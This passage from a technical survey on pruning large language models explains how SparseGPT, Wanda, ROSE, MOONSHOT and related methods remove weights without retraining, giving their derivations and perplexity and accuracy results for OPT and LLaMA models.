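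A large network may thus be necessary to find a solution that a small one can represent, so even if 80% of a trained network's weights can be removed, training wouldn't necessarily have worked without them. But there may be other ways to find the right signs. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) changes how a sparse network represents its weights during training, which helps them switch sign without a dense network. This improved accuracy with some masks, mostly those that left the early layers fairly dense, but did poorly with others.

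## SparseGPT: removing half the weights of OPT-175B without retraining

Most of the lottery ticket experiments retrained the pruned network, often many times. Few groups could afford to do that with a model like OPT-175B, so a pruning method has to leave the model working without retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts the remaining weights by formula instead of by training, but it needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Before SparseGPT, researchers spent several years finding smaller matrices that could be used instead.

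### Smaller Hessians

Dong, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, pruned each layer separately. They measured how much deleting a weight changes the layer's outputs, before the nonlinear function, rather than the network's final error. Each output depends on only one row of the weight matrix, so weights in different rows don't interact, and the Hessian splits into one block per row. The blocks are identical because every row receives the same inputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means inverting one matrix with 4,096 rows instead of one with 16.8 million.

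Removing 89% of AlexNet's weights with layer-wise pruning raised its error from 43.3% to 50.0% before any retraining. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity raised it to 76.1%. Retraining lowered the error to 43.1% in about 18,000 steps after layer-wise pruning, and to 44.1% in about 5 million steps after magnitude pruning.

A layer's outputs matter only because of what later layers do with them. Dong and colleagues proved a limit on how far the errors can build up, for networks whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero:

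$$\text{final error}\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{l=k+1}^{L}\|\hat W_l\|\Big)\,\varepsilon_k+\varepsilon_L$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the error that pruning causes in the outputs of layer $k$, and $\|\hat W_l\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a later layer's pruned weight matrix. The product can be very large in a deep network, so the limit guarantees little by itself. Dong and colleagues argued that the signal grows by about the same factor as the error, which keeps the relative error manageable.

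Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, kept the network's final loss as the target and approximated its Hessian. They used the empirical Fisher matrix, which multiplies each example's loss gradient by itself and averages the results:

$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla\ell_n\,\nabla\ell_n^{\top}$$

This approximation has the same form as Hassibi and Stork's but uses slopes of the loss instead of slopes of the output, so the same example-by-example recursion gives its inverse. For large networks, the method keeps only square blocks along the diagonal and ignores interactions between weights in different blocks. With blocks of a fixed size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights.

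In small networks, the empirical Fisher matrix and the true Hessian had similar patterns but different scales. The difference in scale does not affect pruning, since multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes neither the ranking of the weights nor the compensating update. A more serious objection is that the matrix becomes zero when a network fits its training data perfectly, because every gradient is then zero. Singh and Alistarh report that the individual gradients did not vanish in the networks they tested.

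When WoodFisher was used to prune ResNet-20, a small image classifier, to 80% sparsity in one shot, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than after magnitude pruning across the whole network. Using larger blocks of the Fisher matrix gave better results, while keeping only the diagonal did worse than magnitude pruning above 30% sparsity, so accounting for interactions between weights was useful. But retraining again removed most of the advantage. ResNet-50, pruned gradually to 80% sparsity, reached 76.76% accuracy with WoodFisher and 76.59% with magnitude pruning.

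### Why the formula is exact for one layer's outputs

Optimal Brain Surgeon assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the error surface around it is a parabola. Neither is quite true of a network's loss, but both are exactly true of the change in a layer's outputs. Let $w$ be one row of the weight matrix, and let $X$ hold the layer's inputs on the calibration data, with one column per example. If pruning changes the row by $\delta$, the squared change in its output is

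$$\|(w+\delta)X-wX\|^2=\|\delta X\|^2=\delta\,XX^{\top}\delta^{\top}$$

The unpruned weights have an error of zero, which is the lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero. There are no higher-order terms, because the output is linear in the weights. The Hessian is exactly $2XX^{\top}$. It doesn't depend on the weights, so it remains correct no matter how far they move. The factor of 2 changes neither the ranking nor the update, and later papers simply write $H=XX^{\top}$. Deleting weight $q$ and adjusting the rest of the row then raises the error by exactly

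$$\varepsilon_q=\frac{w_q^2}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

The entry of $XX^{\top}$ for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the sum of their products over the calibration data, so it indicates whether they tend to rise and fall together. A compensating update depends on this information, because when two inputs move together, changing the weight on one can make up for removing the weight on the other.

In *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly by removing whole inputs and estimating each as a weighted sum of those that remained. They removed half the parameters of BERT, a language model with about 0.1 billion weights. Its average score on eight language tests fell from 87.5 to 80.5, and adjusting the remaining weights using these estimates raised it to 85.7 without training. Much of the information in the removed inputs was therefore also present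 in the others.

However, the formula is exact only for the outputs of one layer on the calibration data. Pruning can still damage the model if the calibration text leaves out inputs that matter, or if later layers are very sensitive to small changes in a particular output.

Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, took advantage of this exactness to delete weights one at a time, as Hassibi and Stork had done, in networks with tens of millions of weights. Dong and colleagues had scored all of a layer's weights with a single inverse, and those scores go out of date as weights disappear. After weight $p$ is gone, the right Hessian for the others is the old one without row and column $p$. Inverting it from scratch at every step would be slow, but one step of Gaussian elimination gets the new inverse from the old one:

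$$(H_{-p})^{-1}=\Big(H^{-1}-\frac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}\,H^{-1}_{p,:}\Big)_{-p}$$

The subscript $-p$ means dropping row and column $p$. For a row with $d$ weights, this takes on the order of $d^2$ operations instead of $d^3$.

The program also has to determine how many weights each row should lose. Frantar and colleagues pruned every row separately in a trial run, recorded how much error each deletion added, and then chose the deletions across the whole layer that added the least error. This method is still greedy because it makes the best deletion available at each step, so the final mask may not be the best possible. Finding the best mask is impractical for large layers.

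A version of BERT that answers questions about a passage scored 88.5 before pruning and 82.1 after the method cut its arithmetic to a quarter. With the same reduction, it scored 18.8 using AdaPrune, an earlier method that removes the smallest weights and then readjusts the others, and 9.2 using magnitude pruning. None of the three methods retrained the model.

### One sequence of inverses for every row

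Optimal Brain Compression prunes ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, in a little over an hour on one GPU. OPT-175B has about 7,000 times as many weights, and the running time grows faster than the number of weights. Pruning at this scale is difficult because each row has its own mask. A row that keeps weights 1 and 3 needs the inverse of the part of $H$ that covers inputs 1 and 3, while a row that keeps weights 2 and 3 needs a different inverse. Neither is a submatrix of the inverse of the full $H$.

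Each inversion takes on the order of $d^3$ operations in a layer with $d$ inputs. If the layer also has $d$ rows, the total is on the order of $d^4$. Giving every row the same mask would avoid the repeated inversions, but it would require deleting whole columns, which does much more damage than deleting single weights.

Frantar and Alistarh avoided this by restricting which weights can compensate for a deletion. SparseGPT goes through the columns from left to right. When it deletes a weight in column $j$, it adjusts only the weights to the right of column $j$ in the same row. Weights to the left stay fixed, even those the mask keeps.

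Suppose rows A and B each have five weights, and SparseGPT removes weights 1 and 4 from row A and weight 2 from row B. At column 1, it deletes row A's weight and adjusts that row's weights 2 to 5. At column 2, it deletes row B's weight and adjusts that row's weights 3 to 5, leaving weight 1 unchanged. At column 4, it deletes row A's weight and can adjust only weight 5 to compensate.

As a result, the weights that can still change at column $j$ are the same in every row, namely those from column $j$ onwards. All rows can share one sequence of inverses:

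$$(H_{1:,1:})^{-1},\ (H_{2:,2:})^{-1},\ \dots,\ (H_{d:,d:})^{-1}$$

where $H_{j:,j:}$ is $H$ without its first $j-1$ rows and columns. The elimination step above gets each inverse from the one before. Computing the whole sequence takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, and so does updating the weights, so the total cost falls from the fourth power of the layer's width to the third. In OPT-175B, where most layers have 12,288 inputs, that removes a factor of about 12,000.

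The published pseudocode ranks weights by $w_c^2/[H^{-1}]_{cc}^2$, with a square in the denominator that the formula for $\varepsilon_q$ doesn't have. This is because the symbol $H^{-1}$ changes its meaning partway through the pseudocode. An early line replaces the inverse with the transpose of its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $L$ for which $H^{-1}=LL^{\top}$. An appendix to *ROSE* proves that this one matrix contains the whole sequence:

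$$(H_{j:,j:})^{-1}=L_{j:,j:}\,L_{j:,j:}^{\top}$$

The top-left entry of this product is $L_{jj}^2$, so the square of the Cholesky factor's diagonal entry is the denominator in the formula. For the two linked weights in the earlier three-weight example, the diagonal entries of $L$ are 2.265 and 0.707, and their squares are 5.128 and 0.5. The second square gives weight 2 a saliency of 1.21, compared with 0.118 when weight 1 could still be adjusted.

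That tenfold difference is an extreme case, because only one other weight could compensate for the deleted one. In a language model, a deleted weight usually has thousands of others to its right. Frantar and Alistarh compared SparseGPT with exact reconstruction on the first half of OPT-2.7B, using the same masks. SparseGPT's layer errors were about 20% higher on average, and only about 10% higher in some of the layers with the most inputs.

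### Choosing the mask in blocks of 128 columns

The program must also choose which weights to delete. If it chose them one column at a time, every column would lose half its weights, and the rule would reduce to magnitude pruning because the denominator is the same for every row in a column. But large language models have a few input features much more sensitive than the rest, and the columns for those inputs should keep more of their weights.

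A mask chosen entirely in advance can't account for the changes that compensation later makes to the weights. SparseGPT therefore chooses the mask for 128 columns at a time. In tests on OPT-2.7B, blocks of a few hundred columns worked about equally well, while single columns and blocks of 4,096 or more did clearly worse.

The full procedure for a layer is:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and compute $XX^{\top}$ for the layer's inputs. Add a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse.
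2. Compute the inverse and its Cholesky factor.
3. At the start of each block of 128 columns, score the block's weights with the formula for $\varepsilon_q$ and mark the lowest-scoring half for deletion.
4. Go through the block column by column. Set the marked weights to zero and adjust the weights to their right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the last column.

For 2:4 sparsity, the blocks are four columns wide, and each row loses the two weights with the lowest scores in each block.

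### OPT-175B after one pass

For calibration, Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of web text. That is about 262,000 tokens, or 21 for each of the 12,288 inputs to a typical layer of OPT-175B. They pruned every layer to the same sparsity, except the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer. Pruning the whole model took about four hours on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

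| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 | not reported |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | 12.96 |
| OPT-30B | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | 10.90 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 43,000 is hardly better than giving every token the same probability. Magnitude pruning had removed half of AlexNet's weights without loss, but it does not account for the uneven inputs of large language models and makes these models useless at the same sparsity.

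SparseGPT slightly improved perplexity on WikiText, from 8.35 to 8.21, but not on other texts. Perplexity rose from 12.01 to 12.37 on a collection of newspaper articles and from 10.13 to 10.36 on C4, even though the calibration text also came from C4. Those rises correspond to increases in loss of 0.03 and 0.02 nats per token. Deleting half the weights seems to have done a little damage, but very little for a model that was not retrained.

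Results for the smaller OPT-1.3B help separate the effect of the mask from the effect of compensation. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity raised the model's perplexity from 14.62 to about 17,000. AdaPrune also selects weights by magnitude but then adjusts the remaining ones, and it reached 32.52. SparseGPT, which chooses the mask and adjusts the weights together, reached 17.46. Compensation therefore repaired most of the damage even after a poor choice of weights, and a better choice repaired much of the rest.

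The OPT-175B result shows that each pruned layer already contained replacements for its deleted weights, and that a linear formula could find these replacements from a small sample of ordinary text. The deleted weights may therefore have been in use before pruning.

The 2:4 pattern raised perplexity more, by 0.39 points for OPT-175B and 4.71 for OPT-2.7B, because it deletes two of every four weights even where all four matter. A looser pattern, with four zeros in every eight weights, raised the perplexity of OPT-175B by only 0.10, to 8.45.

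Frantar and Alistarh put the limit for unstructured pruning of OPT-175B at about 60%, or more than 100 billion weights. At that sparsity, SparseGPT's perplexity was comparable to that of magnitude pruning at 10%. Perplexity rose faster beyond 60%, though they still considered SparseGPT's results at 80% reasonable.

Later layers were more sensitive to pruning than earlier ones. When Frantar and Alistarh applied the 2:4 pattern to two thirds of the model, they got the best results by leaving the last third unpruned. With only the first half of OPT-175B's layers pruned, perplexity on C4 was 10.22, compared with 10.13 for the unpruned model and 10.92 with all layers pruned. Pruning the second half therefore accounted for almost 90% of the increase. This may be because intact later layers can correct some of the errors from pruned earlier ones, rather than because early layers contain more unnecessary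 weights.

Pruning also combined well with quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. If half of the weights are zero and the others take four bits each, the model needs an average of three bits per weight, counting the one bit per weight that marks whether it was kept. OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.29 in this form, which is better than the 8.68 it had when all its weights were kept at three bits each.

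### Are larger models easier to prune?

In the OPT family, pruning generally raised the loss less in larger models. At 50% sparsity, the loss on C4 rose by 0.230 nats per token for the 125-million-weight model, 0.073 for the 13-billion-weight model and 0.022 for OPT-175B. Frantar and Alistarh suggested that large models have more weights than they need.

Larger LLaMA-2 models also lost less accuracy when pruned. According to *ROSE*, SparseGPT at 70% sparsity lowered average accuracy on seven common-sense tests by about 21 points for the 7-billion-weight model, 19 for the 13-billion and 8 for the 70-billion. In Kong and colleagues' Llama 3.1 results, the larger model lost less on benchmarks but more on WikiText.

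However, size doesn't reliably predict how much pruning harms models from different families. Meta trained its Llama models on trillions of tokens, compared with a few hundred billion at most for OPT, and pruning raises perplexity much more in Llama models than in OPT models of the same size. The table compares the WikiText perplexity of models pruned by SparseGPT to the 2:4 pattern. The OPT figures come from Frantar and Alistarh and the others from *ROSE*, which used the same amount and kind of calibration text.

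| Model | Unpruned | 2:4 | Rise in loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 14.20 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 11.00 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.14 | 16.33 | 0.98 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 12.96 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 8.77 | 0.59 |

LLaMA-2-13B lost more than twice as much as OPT-6.7B, although it has almost twice as many weights. The 60% limit doesn't hold for every model either. At 60% sparsity, SparseGPT raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B from 6.14 to 15.23.

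Smaller models differ even more. In *MOONSHOT*, Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to prune Llama-3.2-3B to 50% sparsity, and its perplexity on C4 rose from 11.34 to 17.61. That is an increase of 0.44 nats per token, compared with 0.10 for OPT-2.7B. Part of the difference may be because Afriat and colleagues computed the Hessians once, while SparseGPT normally recomputes them as pruning changes the inputs to later layers. Llama-3.2-3B may also have had fewer spare weights, because Meta made it by pruning a larger model and training it further.

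The gap between families may exist because longer training stores more in each weight, leaving fewer weights that are easy to replace. The numbers fit this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of training length. The families also differ in architecture, training text, and how they divide text into tokens, which affects perplexity. Pruning copies of one model saved at different points in its training would be a cleaner test.

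Even so, the comparison shows that the best-known result isn't a general estimate of how many weights a language model can spare. OPT-175B could work almost as well without half its weights, but it is a very large model trained on relatively little text for its size.

### Changing the order of the columns

SparseGPT processes columns in the order the model stores them. It can adjust almost the whole row to compensate for the first weights it deletes, but almost none of the row for the last. Frantar and Alistarh kept the stored order for simplicity, reasoning that it is usually random.

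*ROSE* shows that in some layers, the order in which SparseGPT prunes columns affects the error. In one attention layer of LLaMA-2-7B, large weights were concentrated in a few neighbouring columns. Most of the layer's error appeared late in the pass, when SparseGPT reached the block with the largest weights and had few columns left to adjust. The earlier SparseGPT pruned that block, the lower the layer's final error was.

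ROSE is a version of SparseGPT that starts with the columns where it expects pruning to cause the most error. It multiplies each weight's size by the size of its input to predict which weights will be removed, then adds up the scores of those weights for each column and each block of 128 columns. It sorts the columns within each block, and then the blocks, from the highest total to the lowest. After pruning, it restores the original column order, so the finished model runs as before. ROSE must set the order before pruning because a Cholesky factor gives the right sequence of inverses for only one order. It reorders only layers in which the totals differ widely between blocks.

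The gain within a layer can be considerable. In an attention layer of LLaMA-2-7B, reordering lowered the error by 18% at 70% sparsity and by 24% at 90%. For whole models, the gains in WikiText perplexity are mostly small:

| Model and sparsity | Unpruned | SparseGPT | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 70% | 5.47 | 27.68 | 26.38 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, 70% | 3.32 | 9.34 | 9.29 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 60% | 6.14 | 15.23 | 15.50 |
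| LLaMA-3-8B, 80% | 6.14 | 203.45 | 172.14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 2:4 | 6.14 | 16.33 | 15.84 |
| Mistral-7B, 80% | 5.32 | 78.69 | 78.96 |

The improvement is largest where the model is already unusable, and two of these results are slightly worse than SparseGPT's. Reordering increased the time to prune LLaMA-2-7B only from 4.76 to 5.15 minutes. The modest gains suggest that the fixed order was not SparseGPT's main weakness, which fits the earlier finding that its layer errors were only about 20% above those of exact reconstruction.

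### Changing what the pruning tries to preserve

A pruning method can closely reproduce every layer's outputs and still harm the model, because some output errors matter much more than others. Afriat and colleagues' MOONSHOT therefore combines the layer-wise error with an estimate of how much pruning raises the training loss, using the empirical Fisher matrix as WoodFisher does.

They first swapped the two objectives in existing methods to see which worked better. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B on C4 was 27.15 with the layer-wise error and 29.14 with the loss estimate. With Wanda, which doesn't adjust the remaining weights, the loss estimate did better, at 30.48 compared with 35.71 for the layer-wise error. Results on image classifiers were also mixed, so neither objective was consistently better.

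MOONSHOT minimises a weighted average of the two:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{layer-wise error}}{\text{its value with all weights at zero}}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{estimated rise in loss}}{\text{its value with all weights at zero}}$$

Dividing by those values puts the two terms on the same scale. Afriat and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and found that 0.9 worked well for language models, so a small contribution from the loss estimate was enough.

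SparseGPT is fast because its rows don't each need their own inverse Hessian, but with the combined objective they do. The layer-wise part of the Hessian is still the same for every row, but the loss gradients differ. With 128 calibration samples, each row's gradient part is built from only 128 vectors, so the program can invert the shared part once and then correct it for each row by inverting a 128-by-128 matrix. This was up to six times as fast as inverting every row's matrix in full, and pruning Llama-3.2-3B took less than 40 minutes on one GPU. To limit the computation, Afriat and colleagues used the combined objective only in the attention layers and pruned the others by layer-wise error alone.

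The table gives perplexity on C4 and average accuracy on seven tests, with SparseGPT's result first and MOONSHOT's second.

| Model and sparsity | Unpruned perplexity | Perplexity after pruning | Unpruned accuracy (%) | Accuracy after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 60% | 14.02 | 63.63 → 50.28 | 52.71 | 41.85 → 42.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 60% | 11.34 | 33.63 → 28.23 | 60.28 | 47.47 → 48.96 |
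| Llama-3.2-1B, 2:4 | 14.02 | 53.59 → 50.99 | 52.71 | 41.32 → 41.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2:4 | 11.34 | 30.00 → 28.79 | 60.28 | 47.83 → 47.77 |

At 60% sparsity, MOONSHOT lowered perplexity by 21% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger. This is more than ROSE usually gained by reordering columns, though the two papers tested different models. Accuracy improved much less, and not at all at 2:4 sparsity. Even with the better objective, Llama-3.2-3B at 60% sparsity scored 11 points below the unpruned model.

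## Wanda: pruning LLaMA by weight size times input size

SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete and then adjusts the ones that remain. Sun and colleagues found that deleting half the weights in Meta's LLaMA models works about as well without the adjustment, provided the weights are well chosen. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. The name stands for "pruning by weights and activations", where activations are the values that flow between layers.

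### Why magnitude pruning fails in large language models

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or features, which every layer reads and updates. In large models, a few of these features are far larger than the rest. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues studied these outlier features in *LLM.int8()* (2022) because they interfere with storing a model's numbers in eight bits. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, they counted 150,000 extreme values per text sequence, all in the same six features. Setting those features to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing six randomly chosen features raised it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues describe the outliers as up to 20 times larger than other features, and Sun and colleagues describe them as about 100 times larger.

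Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs, so it can badly misjudge a weight that reads an outlier. Suppose a neuron has two inputs:

| Weight | Typical input | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.02, which changes the output by 2. Deleting the other weight would change it by only 0.5, even though that weight is 25 times larger.

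Outlier features make it dangerous to ignore the inputs, but they probably don't explain the whole failure of magnitude pruning. Dettmers and colleagues found them in every layer only in models with at least about 6.7 billion weights, but magnitude pruning also ruins much smaller models, such as OPT-125M. It also harms some large models much more than others, so the presence of outliers alone doesn't predict how much damage it will do. Sun and colleagues report that OPT-13B's perplexity reached about 9,000 at 20% sparsity, while LLaMA-65B's rose only from 3.56 to 5.90 at 50%.

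### The score and the code

Wanda gives the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|x_j\|$$

where $\|x_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. It then compares weights only within a row of the matrix, meaning weights that feed the same output. At 50% sparsity, every row loses the half of its weights with the lowest scores. In PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, this takes a few lines:

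```python
def wanda(W, X, sparsity):            # W: outputs x inputs, X: inputs x tokens
    score = W.abs() * X.norm(dim=1)   # weight size times input size
    k = int(sparsity * W.shape[1])    # number to delete in each row
    lowest = score.argsort(dim=1)[:, :k]
    return W.scatter(1, lowest, 0.0)
```

Wanda prunes the layers from first to last and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it. For 2:4 sparsity, it compares the weights in each group of four and deletes two of them.

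Wanda computes its scores quickly because it doesn't invert a matrix. For LLaMA-65B, scoring the weights took 5.6 seconds, compared with 1,353 seconds for SparseGPT, not counting the time both methods need to run calibration text through the model.

### Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer

Sun and colleagues show that Wanda's score is a simplified version of SparseGPT's. With the small constant $\lambda$ that SparseGPT adds to the diagonal, its score is

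$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves the inverse of $XX^{\top}$. The diagonal entries of $XX^{\top}$ are the values $\|x_j\|^2$. Without the off-diagonal entries, the inverse has $1/\|x_j\|^2$ in position $j$, so the score becomes

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\|x_j\|^2}=\big(|W_{ij}|\cdot\|x_j\|\big)^2$$

This is the square of Wanda's score, and squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order.

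The result is also Optimal Brain Damage with a different error. If the error is half the squared change in a layer's output, its curvature along weight $W_{ij}$ is $\|x_j\|^2$, and the 1989 saliency $\tfrac12hw^2$ becomes $\tfrac12\|x_j\|^2W_{ij}^2$. Of the three approximations in the 1989 derivation, only the diagonal one remains, because the other two are exact for a layer's outputs. When pruning deletes two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from a row, the squared change in the row's output is

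$$\|w_1x_1+w_2x_2\|^2=w_1^2\|x_1\|^2+w_2^2\|x_2\|^2+2w_1w_2\,x_1\!\cdot x_2$$

and Wanda ignores the last term.

Wanda also leaves out how strongly the network's final error depends on each output, which the 1989 formula included. Comparing weights within a row partly avoids the problem, because they all feed the same output.

### The same accuracy with a higher perplexity

The table gives results at 50% sparsity. Perplexity is on WikiText, and accuracy is the average over seven zero-shot tests.

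| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Accuracy, unpruned → Wanda (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 59.99 → 54.21 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 | 62.59 → 59.33 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 66.97 → 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 67.08 → 67.03 |

Wanda and SparseGPT perform almost equally well on all four models. More surprisingly, Wanda raised the loss of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B by the same amount, 0.25 nats per token, but accuracy fell by 5.8 points in the smaller model and only 0.3 in the larger one.

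The two measures can disagree because a multiple-choice test records only which answer the model scores highest. A 0.25-nat increase in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 22%, but a model that scores the right answer far above the others can still choose correctly after a drop of that size. LLaMA-65B may have wider margins between the right answer and the others, although these results don't test that. Another possible reason, as with Llama 3.1 70B, is that pruning erased memorised passages.

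LLaMA-65B's scores on individual tasks also changed in ways the average doesn't show. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 52.90% to 50.51%. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 69.68% to 71.48%, but that is only five more correct answers out of 277.

Pruning lowers accuracy more on tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, LLaMA-13B fell from 52.92% to 46.04%, about twice its loss on the zero-shot tests. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) used an AI agent to decide how much to prune each layer of Qwen3-8B with Wanda's scores. The model's MMLU accuracy still fell from 77.4% to 56.7% at 43% sparsity.

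### Which weights to compare

Sun and colleagues also varied the score and the choice of which weights to compare independently. They pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity with each combination of the two and left the remaining weights unchanged. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

| Weights compared | Magnitude | SparseGPT's score | Wanda's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 17.29 | 7.91 | 7.95 |
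| Blocks of 128 inputs | 16.82 | 8.02 | 8.12 |
| Same output (one row) | 13.41 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
| Same input (one column) | 8.86 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

All three scores give 8.86 when the program compares only weights that share an input. Within a column, every weight has the same $\|x_j\|$, so multiplying by it doesn't change the ranking. Magnitude pruning therefore works fairly well when it doesn't compare weights on inputs of different sizes. This change closes about three quarters of the gap in loss per token between ordinary magnitude pruning and Wanda, without calibration data. The rest of the gap probably remains because this rule deletes half the weights on every input, including the outliers, while Wanda can keep more of the weights on large inputs.

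When weights were compared within a row, Wanda's simpler score did slightly better than SparseGPT's, probably because the remaining weights were not adjusted in this experiment. Wanda's score describes that kind of deletion, while SparseGPT's estimates the damage after the other weights have been adjusted.

Comparing within rows also helped in other language models. It lowered the perplexity of OPT-2.7B from 22.66 to 14.22. But on two image classifiers, comparing across the whole layer was slightly better. One of them was a Transformer, so architecture alone doesn't explain the difference.

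### When adjusting the other weights helps

When Sun and colleagues added SparseGPT's compensating updates to Wanda, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity stayed at 7.26, or rose to 7.32 if they chose the whole mask before making the updates. The updates slightly lowered perplexity at 2:4 sparsity, from 11.53 to 10.89. At 70% sparsity they lowered it from 84.50 to 29.65, though the model was still far worse than before pruning.

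Pruning to 50% sparsity raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26. Training all the remaining weights for up to three days on four GPUs, with the mask fixed, lowered perplexity to 5.98 and raised accuracy from 54.21% to 58.15%. The remaining weights could therefore compensate for much of the damage, but reproducing each layer's old outputs more closely did not achieve this.

This doesn't hold for every model. At 50% sparsity, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 19.12 with Wanda and 17.44 with SparseGPT, compared with 14.62 before pruning. SparseGPT's advantage there may come from its weight updates, its choice of which weights to remove, or both.

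### Do trained models contain exact sparse subnetworks?

Wanda does not change the weights it keeps. Sun and colleagues concluded that large language models contain effective sparse subnetworks that are "exact", meaning that they use the trained model's weights unchanged.

This is literally true, but how effective the subnetworks are depends on the sparsity. Pruning 20% of OPT-13B's weights with Wanda changed its perplexity from 10.13 to 10.07, so the subnetwork did as well as the full network on that test. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-13B has about as many nonzero weights as the unpruned LLaMA-7B. The pruned model had a higher perplexity than LLaMA-7B (6.15 vs. 5.68) and about the same zero-shot accuracy (59.33% vs. 59.99%), but scored better on MMLU (46.04% vs. 39.85%).

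Wanda may also miss much better subnetworks. Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, froze a model's weights and trained only the mask to lower the model's loss. Each weight has an adjustable number $P_{ij}$, which sets its entry in a soft mask between zero and one:

$$M_{ij}=\sigma\left(\frac{\alpha P_{ij}+g_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between zero and one, and $g_{ij}$ is random noise. During training, the program raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\tau$, which pushes the entries towards zero or one. A penalty keeps the overall sparsity near its target. Training starts from Wanda's mask and uses about 2.1 billion tokens. This took 276 GPU-hours for LLaMA-3.1-8B, while Wanda needs minutes.

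The table compares the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 5.84 and an average accuracy of 63.89% before pruning.

| Sparsity | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, learned mask | Accuracy, Wanda (%) | Accuracy, learned mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.64 | 7.66 | 55.81 | 57.71 |
| 60% | 21.66 | 8.82 | 45.19 | 54.47 |

Wanda therefore misses a much better exact subnetwork at 60% sparsity. But the supermask experiments showed that choosing a mask can be a form of training, and here the program made billions of keep-or-delete choices to fit the training text. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a learned mask at 50% sparsity lowered perplexity on WikiText from 14.17 to 11.89, but average accuracy fell from 49.10% to 44.93%. The mask had probably adapted the model to text like WikiText.

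Wanda's mask is less effective but is better evidence about the original model. Apart from the weights, it depends on only one number per input, the input's overall size, so little of a task can be learned from the calibration text. Almost all of the pruned model's ability must therefore come from the trained weights.

### Beyond 60% sparsity

One-shot pruning degrades models quickly beyond 60% sparsity. At 60%, Wanda and SparseGPT both raised LLaMA-2-70B's perplexity from 3.12 to 4.98. At 80%, perplexity reached 25.86 with SparseGPT and about 100 with Wanda, even though the pruned model still had about 14 billion nonzero weights. That is twice as many as the unpruned LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68.

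Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, argue that this "sparsity wall" comes from pruning one layer at a time. Small errors build up from layer to layer, earlier layers can't adapt to changes in later ones, and a mask that reproduces each layer's outputs may not be the best one for predicting text. Their method, ELSA, works on the whole model's loss $f$ instead. It keeps two copies of the weights, a dense copy $x$ and a sparse copy $z$, and repeats three steps:

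1. Train $x$ to lower $f(x)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x-z+u\|^2$, which pulls it towards the sparse copy.
2. Set $z$ to $x+u$ with the least important entries replaced by zero.
3. Add the remaining difference, $x-z$, to the running total $u$.

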